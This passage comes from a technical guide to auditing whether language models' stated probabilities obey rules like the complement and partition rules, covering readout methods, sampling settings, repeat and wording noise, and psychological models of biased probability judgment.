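Suppose a model writes "95", with probabilities of 0.8 for a first digit of 9 and 0.2 for 8, and of 0.9 for a second digit of 5 and 0.1 for 0. The weighted averages of the digits are 8.8 and 4.5, which give 88 + 4.5, or 92.5%. On the movie reviews, this method raised the number of distinct values from eight to 630. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately right because the second digit's probabilities depend on the first digit.

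A one-digit answer such as "2" may be complete or may be the start of "20", so *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) scores each number together with a marker that ends the answer. Without the marker, the software would also count the probabilities of 20 through 29 toward "2".

### Counted answers

The frequency readout needs only text, so it works with any service. The auditor has to sort the replies into yes and no before counting them, and replies that fit neither category cause the same problem as low token mass. If a model answers yes ten times, answers no five times, and refuses five times, the report is 0.67 if the auditor drops the refusals and 0.50 if the auditor includes them in the total.

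Sorting answers by meaning takes judgment when the model answers in its own words. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives an example about a patient. For one prompt, a model gives "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. For an equivalent prompt, it gives them 0.20 and 0.40. Both phrases mean that the case is urgent, and their total is 0.60 each time. An auditor who counted only "urgent review" would see a drop from 0.45 to 0.20, even though the total probability for urgent answers had not changed.

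Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, used a language model to group those with the same meaning, and excluded refusals and answers that were cut off. With 16 answers, a reported probability can only be a multiple of 0.0625. An outcome with a true probability of 0.03 would be reported as zero about 61% of the time.

The answers' frequencies also sum to one automatically, because each is a share of the same set of answers. The same happens if an auditor asks only whether the bill will pass and counts both the yeses and the nos. A frequency readout tests the complement rule only if the auditor asks about the event and its complement separately and counts the yeses to each.

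### Temperature, top-p and rounding

Sampling settings change the probabilities that the frequency readout measures. The temperature formula from the first section has an equivalent form, which *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) uses. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p(v)$ at temperature 1 gets

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 in effect squares each of the model's probabilities and renormalizes them. Suppose three candidates are equally likely and, for a separate yes/no question about each, a model gives yes a probability of 1/3 and no 2/3. The squares are 1/9 and 4/9, and renormalizing gives yes a probability of 0.20. The three yes probabilities then sum to 0.60, although the model's original probabilities were coherent.

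| Temperature | Report for each candidate | Sum for three candidates | Sum for a candidate and its complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 1.24 | 1 |

The complement pair always sums to one because the formula treats yes and no alike. Asked about the complement, the model gives yes 2/3 and no 1/3, and a temperature of 0.5 turns these into 0.80 and 0.20. An auditor who tests only complements will therefore miss this artifact.

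For one-word answers, the auditor can reverse the effect of temperature by raising the odds to the power $T$. For example, a report of 0.20 at $T = 0.5$ has odds of 0.25. The square root of 0.25 is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 1/3. This doesn't work for a model that reasons before it answers, because the temperature also affects the reasoning it writes.

Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes it, the software sorts the tokens by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total reaches a limit $p$. It sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and renormalizes. Suppose ten outcomes each have a probability of 0.10, and the auditor asks a separate yes/no question about each with $p$ set to 0.9. "No" has a probability of 0.90, which reaches the limit by itself, so the software removes "yes". All ten reported probabilities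 are therefore zero, and they sum to 0 instead of 1.

The cutoff is abrupt. If the yes probability were 0.11, "no" would have only 0.89, so both words would stay and the report would still be 0.11. Checking complement pairs again misses the problem, because when "yes" is dropped and the report is 0, the report for the complement is 1, and the two still sum to 1.

Temperature and top-p can also combine to reduce a probability to zero. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026), three widely used software libraries apply filters such as top-p after the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, a yes probability of 0.25 becomes 0.10, and a top-p limit of 0.9 then removes it. With these settings, every yes probability of 0.25 or less is reported as zero.

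Rounding creates much smaller gaps. It can change the sum of a complement pair by at most one step, which is 0.01 for whole percentages and 0.05 for multiples of 0.05. If the pair is coherent, the sum usually doesn't change because the two errors cancel, as when 0.62 and 0.38 become 0.60 and 0.40. The sum changes by the full 0.05 only if both numbers are exactly halfway between steps and both are rounded up, as when 0.625 and 0.375 become 0.65 and 0.40.

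Rounding errors can add up in a larger partition. Three reports of 1/3, rounded to the nearest 0.05, become 0.35 each and sum to 1.05. The limits also assume that the model rounds to the nearest step. Errors can be much larger if the model instead writes mostly 0.05 or 0.95.

### Jev and Qwen3.8-27B on the same questions

The most detailed comparison of readouts on complementary questions is Li and colleagues' September 2026 study. In 100 of its 160 items, the system had to classify one sentence as entailing another, contradicting it, or doing neither. In the other 60, it had to classify passages from medical research as supporting a yes answer to a question, a no answer, or neither.

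For each of the three labels, X, they asked whether the label is X, whether it is not X, and whether it is one of the other two. This gave 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. Every question defined the labels and stated that exactly one applies, so the two statements in each pair were complements. They put the questions to Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, with Qwen's step-by-step reasoning switched off, and rounded Qwen's reports to two decimals to match Jev's.

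| | Average size of the gap | Average signed gap | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | Yes to both | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen, first-token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen, written number | 0.122 | +0.054 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions, and the average yes probability for each form of question shows where these errors come from. Since exactly one of three labels applies, coherent reports must average 1/3 for "the label is X" and 2/3 for the other two forms.

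| | Coherent average | Jev | Qwen, first-token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| "The label is not X" | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| "The label is Y or Z" | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | Not asked |

Qwen's first-token reports are too low for all three forms. They are lowest relative to the coherent value for "Y or Z", which doesn't contain the word "not", so misreading "not" can't fully explain the low reports. The model gave "the label is entailment" an average of 0.11 and "the label is not entailment" only 0.42. The first-token readout seems biased toward "no" in general, and especially when "yes" would mean agreeing with a complement.

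The low first-token reports also make Qwen's three single-label reports sum to 0.71 on average, compared with 1.14 for Jev. A low temperature can't be the cause, though the sum looks like its effect, because Li and colleagues took the token probabilities before any sampling adjustment. A low temperature would also have left the complement pairs summing to one, but they summed to 0.74.

Qwen's written numbers had gaps larger than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but Qwen's average gap was almost twice as large. This is probably partly because Qwen used a small set of values. A model that mostly writes 0.05 and 0.95 will often produce pairs that sum to exactly one, but when a pair doesn't, the sum can be off by 0.90.

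Li and colleagues tested several other explanations for the difference between Jev and Qwen's first-token readout:

| Comparison | Pairs | Jev's gap | Qwen's first-token gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 480 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Similar reports for "the label is X" | 253 | 0.028 | 0.257 |
| Token mass of at least 0.8 | 465 | 0.064 | 0.292 |
| No double negatives | 320 | 0.057 | 0.385 |
| Jev's two repeats averaged | 480 | 0.063 | 0.293 |

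The second row controls for confidence. A system that answers close to 0 or 1 has less room for small errors, so it can look more coherent just because it is more confident. Among pairs where the two systems' reports were within 0.10 of each other, a difference of 0.229 between the systems remained.

Low token mass was not the problem for the questions about X and "not X" either. The median mass was 0.968, and mass fell below 0.8 on only 1.5% of those questions. It fell below 0.8 on 29.8% of the "Y or Z" questions. Excluding those reduced the average gap between "X" and "Y or Z" from 0.343 to 0.278, so low mass accounted for a limited part of that gap.

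Removing the double negatives, such as "not contradiction", made Qwen look worse because it was most consistent on these labels. Repeat noise was also small. A coherent system with Jev's repeat noise would show an average gap of about 0.013. The corresponding figure for Qwen, from 20 repeated items, was 0.006.

Li and colleagues used a single wording for each form of question, so their study has no paraphrase control. This matters more for Jev than for Qwen. "Not X" and "Y or Z" describe the same event, but Jev's reports for them differed by an average of 0.060, about as much as its complement gap. Li and colleagues also cite another audit of Jev in which a negation changed the answers no more than a paraphrase did. Jev's complement gap could therefore mostly reflect a general sensitivity to wording. For Qwen, the two descriptions differed by 0.106, much less than its first-token gap of 0.293.

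### Other comparisons of written and token probabilities

The two readouts of Qwen also used different prompts. One asked for a single word and the other for JSON probabilities, so some of the difference between their results could come from the prompt rather than the method of extracting a number.

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that the instruction can greatly change the probability a model gives to the same answer. They took answers from five open models on four question sets, held each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and measured the probability of the answer's tokens after different prompts. The average was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which had asked for both an answer and a confidence. The change in instruction accounted for most of the prompt's effect on how token probability compared with stated confidence.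 In eight of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the prompt determined which of the two was better calibrated.

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, come closer to a controlled comparison, because they used the same prompt for both methods. They asked for the likelihood of claims and of their negations. One method averaged five written answers. The other took the five most likely number tokens and averaged their values, weighted by probability. The table gives the share of pairs that missed one by more than each amount:

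| | GPT-4o mini, written | GPT-4o mini, weighted | GPT-4o, written | GPT-4o, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 0.05 | 76.6% | 72.9% | 82% | 75% |
| More than 0.10 | 52.9% | 54.9% | 59% | 58% |
| More than 0.15 | 44.6% | 44.1% | 46% | 52% |

The weighted numbers are much finer than the written ones, but the larger gaps are about as common in both. This suggests coarse values were not the main cause of the gaps in these two models. The result is weaker evidence about readouts in general, because both methods use the same distribution over numbers, while a yes/no question produces a different one.

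The weighted method can also create a gap. Freedman and Toni multiply each value by its probability and add up the results, without dividing by the total probability of the five tokens. If those tokens cover only 0.90 of the probability, every report comes out about 10% too low, and a coherent pair sums to about 0.90. In their printed example, the five tokens cover all of the probability. The smaller models they tried often put words among the top five tokens, so the method didn't work for those models.

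The readout that looks most coherent can depend on which coherence rule is tested. Matta and colleagues had Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking answer factual questions 16 times each and then rate its confidence in each answer. The confidences for the different answers to a question should sum to one. The sums were off by an average of 5.06 when the model wrote its confidence as a number and 4.13 when confidence was measured from true/false token probabilities, because the model rated nearly every answer as almost certain. The frequencies of the sampled answers necessarily summed to one.

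The order was different on the product rule, where written numbers missed by only 0.060, compared with 0.268 for token probabilities and 0.257 for frequencies. The same overconfidence explains this result. A model that reports near certainty about everything satisfies the product rule because 1 × 1 = 1, even if there is no real agreement between its answers.

### Checks to run

For every question, the auditor should record the raw yes probability, the raw no probability, the token mass and the renormalized report. If the raw yes probability is $y$ and the raw no probability is $n$, the report could be anything from $y$ to $1-n$, depending on how the unfinished answers turn out. If the ranges for an event and its complement contain values that sum to one, missing mass could explain the whole gap. The usual fix is a stricter instruction about the answer format. Dropping questions with low mass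 can bias the results, because most of the low-mass questions in Li and colleagues' data had the same form.

Before calculating gaps from written numbers, the auditor should count the distinct values and the share of reports that use the most common ones. If two or three values dominate, the average gap depends on a few large misses, and the auditor should look at those pairs individually. Where token probabilities are available, weighting the digits by their probabilities shows how much of the gap comes from coarse values. Otherwise, the auditor can try another scale. Dai and Wang found that a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than 0 to 100 did, though they didn't test complements.

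The auditor can test the parser on invented replies with known answers, including refusals, ranges, percentages below one and replies that restate the question. The auditor can also read a random sample of real replies, plus every reply behind the largest gaps, because parsing errors tend to produce large gaps. Replies that fail to parse should count as missing, and the audit should report their number separately for each form of question.

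For the frequency readout, the auditor should set the temperature to 1 and turn off top-p and similar filters. If the service doesn't allow this, a three-way partition is a better test for distortion than a complement pair.

Finally, the auditor should repeat the test with a second readout, preferably a written number. Counting one-word answers at a temperature of 1 isn't really a second readout, because it samples from the same distribution that the first-token readout measures directly. Those two should agree except for chance and missing mass, so a disagreement points to a bug. If the gap changes sign with the written number, as it did for Qwen3.8-27B, or disappears, the auditor should attribute at least part of it to the readout or its instruction. If a gap of similar size and direction appears under both readouts, the readout is an unlikely cause, and the auditor can go on to measure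 repeat noise and the effect of wording.

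## Measuring repeat noise, wording effects and the bias that noise leaves

Suppose a model's answers average exactly 0.60 for "the bill passes" and 0.40 for "the bill does not pass", so the model is coherent on average. Each answer also contains random noise that is independent between calls and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Because of this noise, an auditor who asks each question once might get 0.66 and 0.43, a complement gap of 0.09.

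The gap is the sum of the two errors, so its standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.071. The average size of a normally distributed error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. If the noise in the two answers has standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_q$, a coherent model has an average absolute gap of

$$E|p+q-1| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2}$$

which is 0.056 in this example. About 16% of pairs would miss one by more than 0.10.

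Positive and negative errors cancel in signed gaps, so over 100 such pairs the average signed gap would usually be within 0.014 of zero, and closer with more pairs. The average absolute gap would stay at 0.056 even with a million pairs. An average signed gap well away from zero therefore shows that something other than noise is pushing the gaps in one direction. To interpret an average absolute gap, the auditor has to compare it with the noise floor, which is the average absolute gap that a coherent system with the same repeat noise would show.

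It's tempting to subtract the noise floor from the observed average, but this removes too much. Noise adds to a real gap in some pairs and partly cancels it in others, so the two don't simply add up. Their squares do, on average. Here is what happens with the same noise if every pair has the same real gap:

| Real gap | Average absolute gap | After subtracting the floor of 0.056 | After subtracting squares |
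|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.070 | 0.014 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.049 | 0.10 |

For the last column, the auditor averages the squared gaps, subtracts the noise variance of 0.005, and takes the square root.

### Estimating the noise floor

To estimate the noise, the auditor sends exactly the same text several times, each time in a fresh conversation and with the settings used in the rest of the audit. Suppose five repeats of each question give these reports:

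| | Reports | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill passes | 0.62, 0.58, 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.026 |
| Bill does not pass | 0.48, 0.50, 0.44, 0.47, 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.027 |

The noise floor for a single pair of answers is 0.80 × √(0.026² + 0.027²), or about 0.03. Averaging five repeats divides the variance by five, so the standard error of the gap between the means is about 0.017. That gap is 0.09, more than five standard errors from zero, so repeat noise is a poor explanation for it.

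Five repeats give only a rough estimate of one question's noise. With normally distributed noise, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 35%, compared with 10% for 50 repeats. It is usually more efficient to repeat many questions a few times each and average their variances.

Two runs of each question are enough for a quick estimate of the noise floor. The difference between two runs contains two independent errors, as a complement gap does. The average difference between runs therefore equals the noise floor if the negated questions are equally noisy and errors in either direction are equally likely. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a forecasting system built on Qwen2.5-7B twice with different random seeds. Its forecasts differed by 0.06 on average, and 12% of them moved across 0.5. A coherent system with this much noise would therefore show an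 average complement gap of about 0.06. Each forecast was the median of five sampled answers, and the system wrote its own search queries. An auditor of such a system has to repeat the whole process, including the search, because repeating only the last step would miss some of the noise.

The formula with √(2/π) assumes normal noise, which fits badly when a model nearly always writes 0.95 and occasionally writes 0.05. In that case, the auditor can instead subtract each question's mean from its recorded answers, pair the residuals for the event and its complement at random, and average the absolute values of the sums. With $K$ repeats, multiplying the result by √(K/(K−1)) corrects for having estimated the mean from the same answers.

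The floor also has to use the same measure as the violation. A floor in percentage points can't be compared with a log-odds residual, and a floor for the complement rule doesn't apply to a rule that combines five reports.

### Separating wording from repeat noise

Repeating one text can't show how much the result depends on that text. An auditor can separate the two by writing several wordings of each pair of questions and repeating every wording several times. Let $g_{jk}$ be the complement gap from repeat $k$ of wording $j$. Then

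$$g_{jk} = \mu + w_j + e_{jk}$$

where $\mu$ is the gap that all wordings share, $w_j$ is the effect of one wording, with variance $\tau^2$, and $e_{jk}$ is repeat noise, with variance $\sigma^2$. With $J$ wordings and $K$ repeats of each, the variance of the average gap is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar g) = \frac{\tau^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2}{JK}.$$

More repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.04, $\sigma$ is 0.07, and the auditor can afford to ask the pair of questions 60 times:

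| Wordings | Repeats of each | Standard error of the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.025 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.013 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.010 |

An auditor who used one wording and looked only at the variation between repeats would calculate a standard error of 0.009 for the first row, less than a quarter of the true value.

The last row has the smallest error, but with one repeat per wording, variation between repeats can't be separated from variation between wordings. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to their prompts, therefore treats the wording variance from this design as an upper bound. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that studies with one answer per prompt may overestimate the effect of wording for the same reason. Two repeats per wording are enough to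 separate the two. The average variance between repeats of the same wording estimates $\sigma^2$. The variance of the wording averages is $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/K$, so subtracting $\sigma^2/K$ from it gives an estimate of $\tau^2$.

If the auditor uses the same wordings for many questions, part of the wording effect may be common to all of them. Suppose "Estimate the probability that" raises every report by 0.03, and so raises every complement gap by 0.06. The auditor can average this shift away by adding more wordings, but not by adding more questions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on measuring the reliability of scores from language models, separates errors that change the ranking of items from errors that shift every score. Shifts matter in a coherence audit, though not in a study that only ranks items, because the audit compares each sum with a fixed target of one.

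The wordings also have to mean the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method to stay the same across wordings. It also notes that averaging over wordings and repeats doesn't reduce the effect of choices such as the temperature or scoring method, because every answer in the design shares them. The auditor should therefore run the design separately for each readout and report the results side by side.

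### Why answers vary at temperature zero

Identical requests often give different answers even at temperature zero, where decoding is greedy and the answers should match. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

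The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the software adds numbers. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The change slowed generation, from 26 to 42 seconds in a speed test with a smaller model.

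The same rounding changes the probabilities that a first-token readout uses. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran questions through several open models 50 times each, alongside varying batches of other questions, and recorded the ten most probable tokens at every step. About 90% of the probabilities varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% varied by as much as 5 points. Most of the stable probabilities were close to 0, where they had little room to vary. The variation was substantial for probabilities from about 0.1 to 0.9 and similar across models and types of hardware.

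Softmax explains this pattern. If the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" changes by a small amount $\delta$, the probability of "yes" changes by about $p(1-p)\delta$. For a $\delta$ of 0.1, the change is 0.025 at a probability of 0.50 and 0.002 at 0.98. Fu and colleagues found that the scores themselves varied about equally at all probabilities. So on a log-odds scale, this noise is about as large near 0 and 1 as elsewhere, and an auditor who uses log-odds residuals can't assume that extreme reports are stable. The experiments ran on single processors, and models that run across several may vary more.

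A provider can also change the system between calls. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and that it supplies an identifier called a system fingerprint to help users track changes. If the auditor spends Monday asking about events and Friday asking about their complements, a change to the system on Wednesday could look like a complement gap. Alternating the two kinds of question avoids this.

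Setting the temperature to zero is not a good way to reduce the noise floor, because variation that would have appeared between repeats appears between wordings instead. Suppose a model would write "60" with probability 0.31, "65" with probability 0.30, and other numbers the rest of the time. At temperature zero it writes "60" almost every time, but a trivial change to the prompt could make it write "65" every time.

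### A test that removes wording noise

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) used several wordings to look for persistent inconsistency in seven models. It tested total probability by comparing a model's overall report with its reports for each possible case. The cases depended on a hidden fact that the model had to infer from evidence in the prompt.

In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. A careful source is right 85% of the time and a careless one 55%. The prompt gives the share of careful sources, how often claims like this are true, and each source's track record, but it doesn't say whether a newspaper called the Gazette is careful. In five separate conversations, the model gives probabilities for the closure, for the Gazette being careful, for its being careless, and for the closure given each of the two. The correct answers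 satisfy the rule:

$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

where 0.258 is the probability that the Gazette is careful, and 0.114 is the probability of closure if it is. The residual is the log-odds of the model's direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer that its other reports imply. If a model got every part right but put the chance of closure at 0.36 instead of 0.307, the residual would be 0.24.

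Some items state every number, and some use phrases such as "usually". Other items are based on HoVer, a collection of claims that each combine several facts, and use invented names so that models can't answer from memory. Potash asked some questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Let $r_{ik}$ be the residual for test $i$ under wording $k$, and $\bar r_i$ the average over the three wordings. The variance between wordings, averaged over all $n$ tests, gives an estimate of the noise variance, $\hat\sigma^2$. An average of three wordings still contains a third of that variance, so Potash subtracts it:

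$$\text{persistent residual} = \sqrt{\max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^2 - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}\right)}$$

Residuals of 0.6, −0.5 and −0.1 under the three wordings average to zero and count as noise. Residuals of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 have a smaller average magnitude, but they are all positive, so most of that magnitude counts as persistent.

| Model | Mean absolute residual | Wording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rank correlation of residual with error |
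|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.40 |

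GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual and nearly the same wording noise, but GLM's persistent residual is 0.11 and Gemini's is 0.28. These figures imply that noise accounts for almost nine tenths of the mean square of GLM's three-wording averages and only about half of Gemini's. Potash concludes that GLM's answers are mostly unstable, so averaging would help, while Gemini's are inconsistent in a way that asking again won't fix.

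This contrast is only suggestive. The two intervals overlap from 0.10 to 0.25, so GLM's persistent residual could be as large as Gemini's. The data show persistent inconsistency in Gemini and don't show it in GLM, but this doesn't establish that the two models differ.

DeepSeek's persistent residual is larger than its mean residual. This is possible because the persistent residual is calculated by squaring before averaging, so a few large misses dominate it, and because the two columns cover different sets of questions. DeepSeek was almost exactly right on most items, with a median residual of 0.013, and consistently wrong on a few.

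Most of the persistent inconsistency varied from item to item, so subtracting a fixed amount from every report would remove little of it. Haiku's direct answers were still 0.14 above the implied ones on average, and Gemini's were 0.11 below.

The same models did well on simpler checks, which test whether the probabilities for an event and its complement, or for all the possible hidden facts, sum to one. The median deviation from one was at most 0.02 for all seven models, so a complement check alone would have missed most of the problem.

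### Whether the residual predicts errors

Every item in Potash's test has a known correct probability, so the residual can be compared with the error in the direct answer. The rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when the residual was at most 0.1.

Part of the correlation is mechanical, as Potash notes. The residual is the difference between two estimates of the same probability, so it can't be large unless at least one of them is wrong. The direct answer's error also affects both correlated quantities. Suppose the direct and implied answers had independent, normally distributed errors of equal typical size on every item. The rank correlation between the residual and the direct error would then be about 0.37, even though no item was harder than any other. Most of the observed values are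 clearly higher, which suggests that hard items produce both large residuals and large errors. But Haiku's 0.40 is barely above what the mechanical effect alone could produce.

Which of the two answers was more accurate depended on the model. Among tests with residuals above 0.5, the answer implied by the separate reports was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

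The main weakness is the small sample. The persistent residuals are estimated from 83 tests from 57 items, so the intervals are wide. Estimates near zero also tend to be too high, because the formula replaces negative values with zero. Potash therefore relies on whether the interval excludes zero.

Potash also made only one call per wording, so "wording noise" includes ordinary repeat noise. The data therefore don't show whether GLM's noise comes mostly from random sampling, which repeating one wording would remove, or from the wording, which only new wordings would remove. The three wordings were also very similar, so a residual that remained across all three might still disappear with more thorough rewording.

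GLM and DeepSeek ran at a high reasoning setting, Grok at a low one and the others at medium. This difference probably matters less than it seems, because a wording of the same question that drew out more reasoning made the answers neither more nor less coherent.

### Noise that averaging does not remove

So far the noise has averaged zero, so enough repeats remove it. This fails near the ends of the scale, because a probability can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose a model's internal estimate for a minor candidate is 0.02, with noise of 0.05, and it reports 0 whenever the noisy estimate is negative. Its reports will average about 0.031. With nine such candidates and a favorite at 0.82, the internal estimates would sum to 1, but the average reports would sum to about 1.10, however many times the auditor asked.

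Psychologists developed two models of this kind of bias to explain people's probability judgments. In the first, from Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, people estimate how often something happens by counting remembered cases. Someone who wants the probability of rain thinks back over past days and counts the rainy ones. Each memory has a chance $d$ of being misread, so that a dry day counts as rainy or a rainy one as dry. If the true share of rainy days is $p$, the person correctly counts $p(1-d)$ of the days and wrongly adds $(1-p)d$. The average report is

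$$p(1-d) + (1-p)d = (1-2d)p + d.$$

This pulls every report toward 0.5. With a $d$ of 0.10, a probability of 0.02 becomes 0.116 and a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.82. Collecting more answers doesn't remove this bias, because their average only gets closer to the shifted values.

Complements still sum to one, because the pull upward on one equals the pull downward on the other:

$$(1-2d)p + d + (1-2d)(1-p) + d = 1.$$

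A partition with $n$ members has $n$ reports, each with its own $d$, so the sum is

$$(1-2d) + nd = 1 + (n-2)d.$$

For three members, this is $1+d$:

| | True probability | Average report with $d$ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Candidate B | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Candidate C | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.10 |

With ten candidates, the sum would be 1.80.

The same arithmetic gives predictions for other rules when we put all the reports in a rule on one side, so that the total should be zero. If the rule adds as many reports as it subtracts, the $d$ terms cancel, as in the and-or rule, $P(A)+P(B)-P(A \text{ and } B)-P(A \text{ or } B)=0$. If it adds one more report than it subtracts, the average total is $d$, and if it adds two more, the average is $2d$.

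Costello and Watts tested this by asking people about weather in Ireland. In the first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of events such as "cloudy" and "cold". The and-or total averaged 0.66 on a scale of 0 to 100, very close to the predicted zero, but in 49% of cases people rated "A and B" as more probable than one of its parts. Noise can produce both results. When "A and B" is truly almost as probable as $A$, random errors will often reverse their order. In the simple form of the theory, this can't happen more than half the time.

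The second experiment, with 66 people, gave mixed support. As predicted, totals with one extra report were close to each other, and totals with two extra reports were about twice as large. People with higher estimated misreading rates also made more conjunction errors, with a correlation of 0.57. But the and-or total averaged −3.90 and a second total averaged 3.82, when both should have been zero. Combining them gives −0.01, which Costello and Watts present as a close match, but it is close only because the two deviations cancel. A later version of the theory allows for these deviations by giving combined events a higher misreading rate than simple ones.

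### Hedging instead of misreading

The second model produces the same averages without any mistakes in memory. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, propose that people imagine or remember a small number of cases and then hedge, because a small sample is unreliable. Somebody who has tried a fairground game once and won shouldn't conclude that winning is certain. If an event occurs in $S$ of $N$ imagined cases, the report is

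$$\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the hedging. With a $\beta$ of 1, one win in one try gives 2/3. The average report is

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,p + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

which is the misreading formula with $d = \beta/(N+2\beta)$. Eight imagined cases and a $\beta$ of 1 give a $d$ of 0.10, so the three candidates again sum to 1.10 while each complement pair sums to one. The remedy is different, though. Hedging fades as $N$ grows, so somebody who imagined 98 cases would have a $d$ of only 0.01. Averaging many separate answers doesn't have this effect, because each one has already been hedged.

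Under this model, it is reasonable to accept some incoherence for the sake of accuracy. The hedged reports break the partition rule, but if the hedge roughly suits the events, they are closer to the truth on average than raw counts from small samples.

Conditional questions can tell the two models apart. In the misreading model, a person who judges $P(A \mid B)$ counts the cases that look like both and divides by the cases that look like $B$, so errors enter twice. In the Bayesian Sampler, a conditional question works like any other. Take two rare, related events with $P(A)=0.10$, $P(B)=0.05$ and $P(A \text{ and } B)=0.04$, and a $d$ of 0.10:

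| | Correct | Misreading | Bayesian Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P(A \mid B)$ | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| $P(B \mid A)$ | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| $P(A \mid B)P(B) - P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 0 | 0 | 0.028 |

Zhu and colleagues tested related pairs of this kind, including "icy" and "frosty", and found that the Bayesian Sampler fitted people's average judgments better. The better model for the full range of individual answers depended on how many cases people were assumed to imagine.

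### What Zhu and Griffiths found in earlier models

Zhu and Griffiths looked for the same pattern in language models in January 2024. They took 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics, and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of LLaMA-2 for the probability of each event and of several combinations. They repeated each prompt five times at a temperature of 1.

The rules failed in the way the psychological models predict. Totals that added and subtracted equal numbers of reports were close to zero, and the other totals grew with the number of extra reports. The larger model in each family deviated less. The repeated answers also varied most near 0.5 and least near 0 and 1.

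These results are now mostly of historical interest, because all four models are several generations old. They also fit a simpler explanation, since a model that always answered 0.5 would produce the same totals of 0, 0.5 and 1 for zero, one and two extra reports, as Zhu and Griffiths point out. The models' answers varied between repeats, so they weren't constant, but a strong tendency to answer near 0.5 would still be hard to tell from hedging.

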